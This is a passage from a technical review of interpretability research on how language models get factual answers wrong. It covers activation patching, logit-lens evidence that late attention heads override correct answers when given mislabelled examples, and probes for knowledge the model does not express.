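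If the LLaVA models recognise the glacier too late for their early MLPs to recall facts about it, supplying the output of those MLPs should help. For each LLaVA model, Venhoff and colleagues took 100 questions that it got wrong and its text-only counterpart got right. They saved the text-only model's early MLP outputs at the subject's name and inserted them into the LLaVA model's early layers.

| Intervention | Wrong answers recovered (average) |
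|---|---|
| Text-only MLP outputs, at a chosen position | 35% |
| Text-only MLP outputs, at a random position | 16% |
| Back-patching the image's hidden states | 13% |

The first row supports the explanation, but the comparison with the second is not quite fair. Venhoff and colleagues chose the position in the first row by estimating where the insertion would most favour the text-only model's answer, which was the correct one, while the position in the second was random. The 16% isn't a pure chance level either, because the inserted outputs still came from the right subject. Inserting outputs from another subject would show how much of each figure depends on the fact itself.

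Back-patching recovered far fewer answers here than in the two-step experiments, but it used one fixed range of layers for each model instead of the best of hundreds of layer pairs. The models and questions also differ, but the number of attempts could well explain much of the gap.

Asking a model to reason in words before answering lets the subject's name pass through the early layers as text. With this prompt, Pixtral-12B's score rose from 36% to 48%, slightly above that of its text-only counterpart. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score fell by one point, possibly because its answers became less orderly.

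### Overriding a correct answer

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied how misleading examples in a prompt displace a correct answer. Their tasks were text classification, such as deciding whether a review is positive. Each misleading prompt contained examples with consistently wrong labels, followed by a new text to classify. They applied the logit lens at every layer and compared the results with those from prompts with correctly labelled examples.

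In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples had correct or wrong labels. Accuracy then kept rising with correct labels but fell with wrong ones. In GPT-J, this split usually came between layers 13 and 14 of 28. To find out which later components were responsible, Halawi and colleagues switched off parts of GPT-J after layer 16. The table gives average accuracy over 14 datasets.

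| What runs after layer 16 | Wrong labels in the examples | Correct labels in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Nothing | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| MLPs only | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Attention only | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Attention in the late layers causes most of the loss in accuracy. Some attention heads attend to earlier examples of the same class and copy their labels. Removing five such heads, about 1% of the total, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with wrong ones. Removing five random heads had little effect. This is good causal evidence that the later layers override answers, at least in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-NeoX, switching off everything in the late layers raised accuracy by only about 3 points and 1 point, respectively.

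Belrose and colleagues later used the tuned lens and found the same decline in more models. But those errors were labels copied from the prompt. When a model gets a fact wrong without misleading examples, there may be no earlier correct answer to override. Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues' test of DoLa suggests this, since true and false answers began to rise at the same layer instead of one replacing the other.

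### Knowledge that the model doesn't express

The 40% gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured compares how well different scoring methods rank pairs of right and wrong answers. For a question $q$ with correct answers $A$ and plausible wrong answers $B$, a method $S$ scores

$$K_q(S)=\frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{b\in B}\mathbf{1}\left[S(q,a)>S(q,b)\right]$$

A model has hidden knowledge if a method that uses its hidden states gives a higher average $K_q$ than every method that uses only its output probabilities, by a statistically significant margin.

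For one question in the study, Gemma 2 9B had to name the company that makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. It gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. Pairing each of the two correct candidates, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The output probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three of them. A second method asked the model whether each answer was true and used the probability of "True" as the score, which ranked five pairs correctly. The classifier using the hidden states ranked all eight correctly.

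This knowledge is hard to use. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question and used the classifier to choose the best one. Accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%, partly because the right answer was often missing from the sample. Adding it by hand raised accuracy to 32.0%.

The main difficulty for tracing is that the classifier uses a hidden state computed from both the question and a candidate answer, so the input already includes "Volvo Buses". A high score shows that the model can recognise the answer, but not that the answer forms at any layer while the model processes the question alone.

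Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that much supposedly hidden knowledge has already reached the output. They asked a small Qwen model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. A classifier reading the hidden states scored a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time. The difference between the model's own logits for "yes" and "no" did so 89% of the time. This difference largely separated the two groups, but it always fell on the "yes" side of the threshold. Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

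A misplaced threshold can't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because adding the same amount to the score of every candidate answer to a question leaves their order unchanged. Another finding by Villuri and colleagues is a more serious challenge to those results. When models wrote out their own conclusions, simple visible features such as length and format predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did, or better. Comparing the Volvo classifier with such features would show whether it relies on similar ones.

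### Can a trace identify the failure without the correct answer?

Almost all of these diagnoses depended on knowing the correct answer. Biran and colleagues needed it to recognise a successful patch, and Halawi and colleagues to see that layer 16 did better than the last layer. Without the correct answer, a lens can show that one word replaced another, but not whether the change was an error or a correction. With correctly labelled examples, GPT-J did slightly better when all its layers ran, so stopping early helps only someone who already suspects that the prompt is misleading.

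Researchers might use a classifier to apply what they learn from questions with known answers to new questions. *Auto-Patching* (2025) trains one to predict, from a hidden state at layer 15, whether copying that state back to layer 8 will produce the correct answer to a two-step question.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested a similar idea on 25 reasoning tasks. They saved hidden states while a model wrote out its reasoning, then copied each state into a run that had to answer immediately. For new questions from the same task, their classifier ranked a state that led to the correct answer above one that didn't about 84% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 80% in Qwen 2.5 7B. On tasks that needed a different type of reasoning, these rates fell to 65% and 62%.

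Such a classifier predicts whether a patch will help, but does not explain why the model failed. It was trained on reasoning tasks, and its performance drops between types of task, so it is doubtful that it would work for single facts.

Villuri and colleagues' method separates some of the causes. If the hidden states and the logits both distinguish right from wrong, the threshold is wrong. If only the hidden states do, the model isn't expressing what it has computed. If neither does, the model probably hasn't computed the distinction. In a task about following directions on a grid, the small Qwen model couldn't track the longer paths, and both measures were close to chance, as they should have been. But this diagnosis applies to a whole set of questions and requires their correct answers. Fixing the threshold requires less information, since knowing that half the conclusions were valid was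 enough to set it.

Errors are hardest to spot in a trace when the model has learned something false. If its training data repeatedly gave Merkel's mother tongue as French, "French" should form at the subject, move to the answer position and rise through the last layers as a true answer would, so the trace may look normal.
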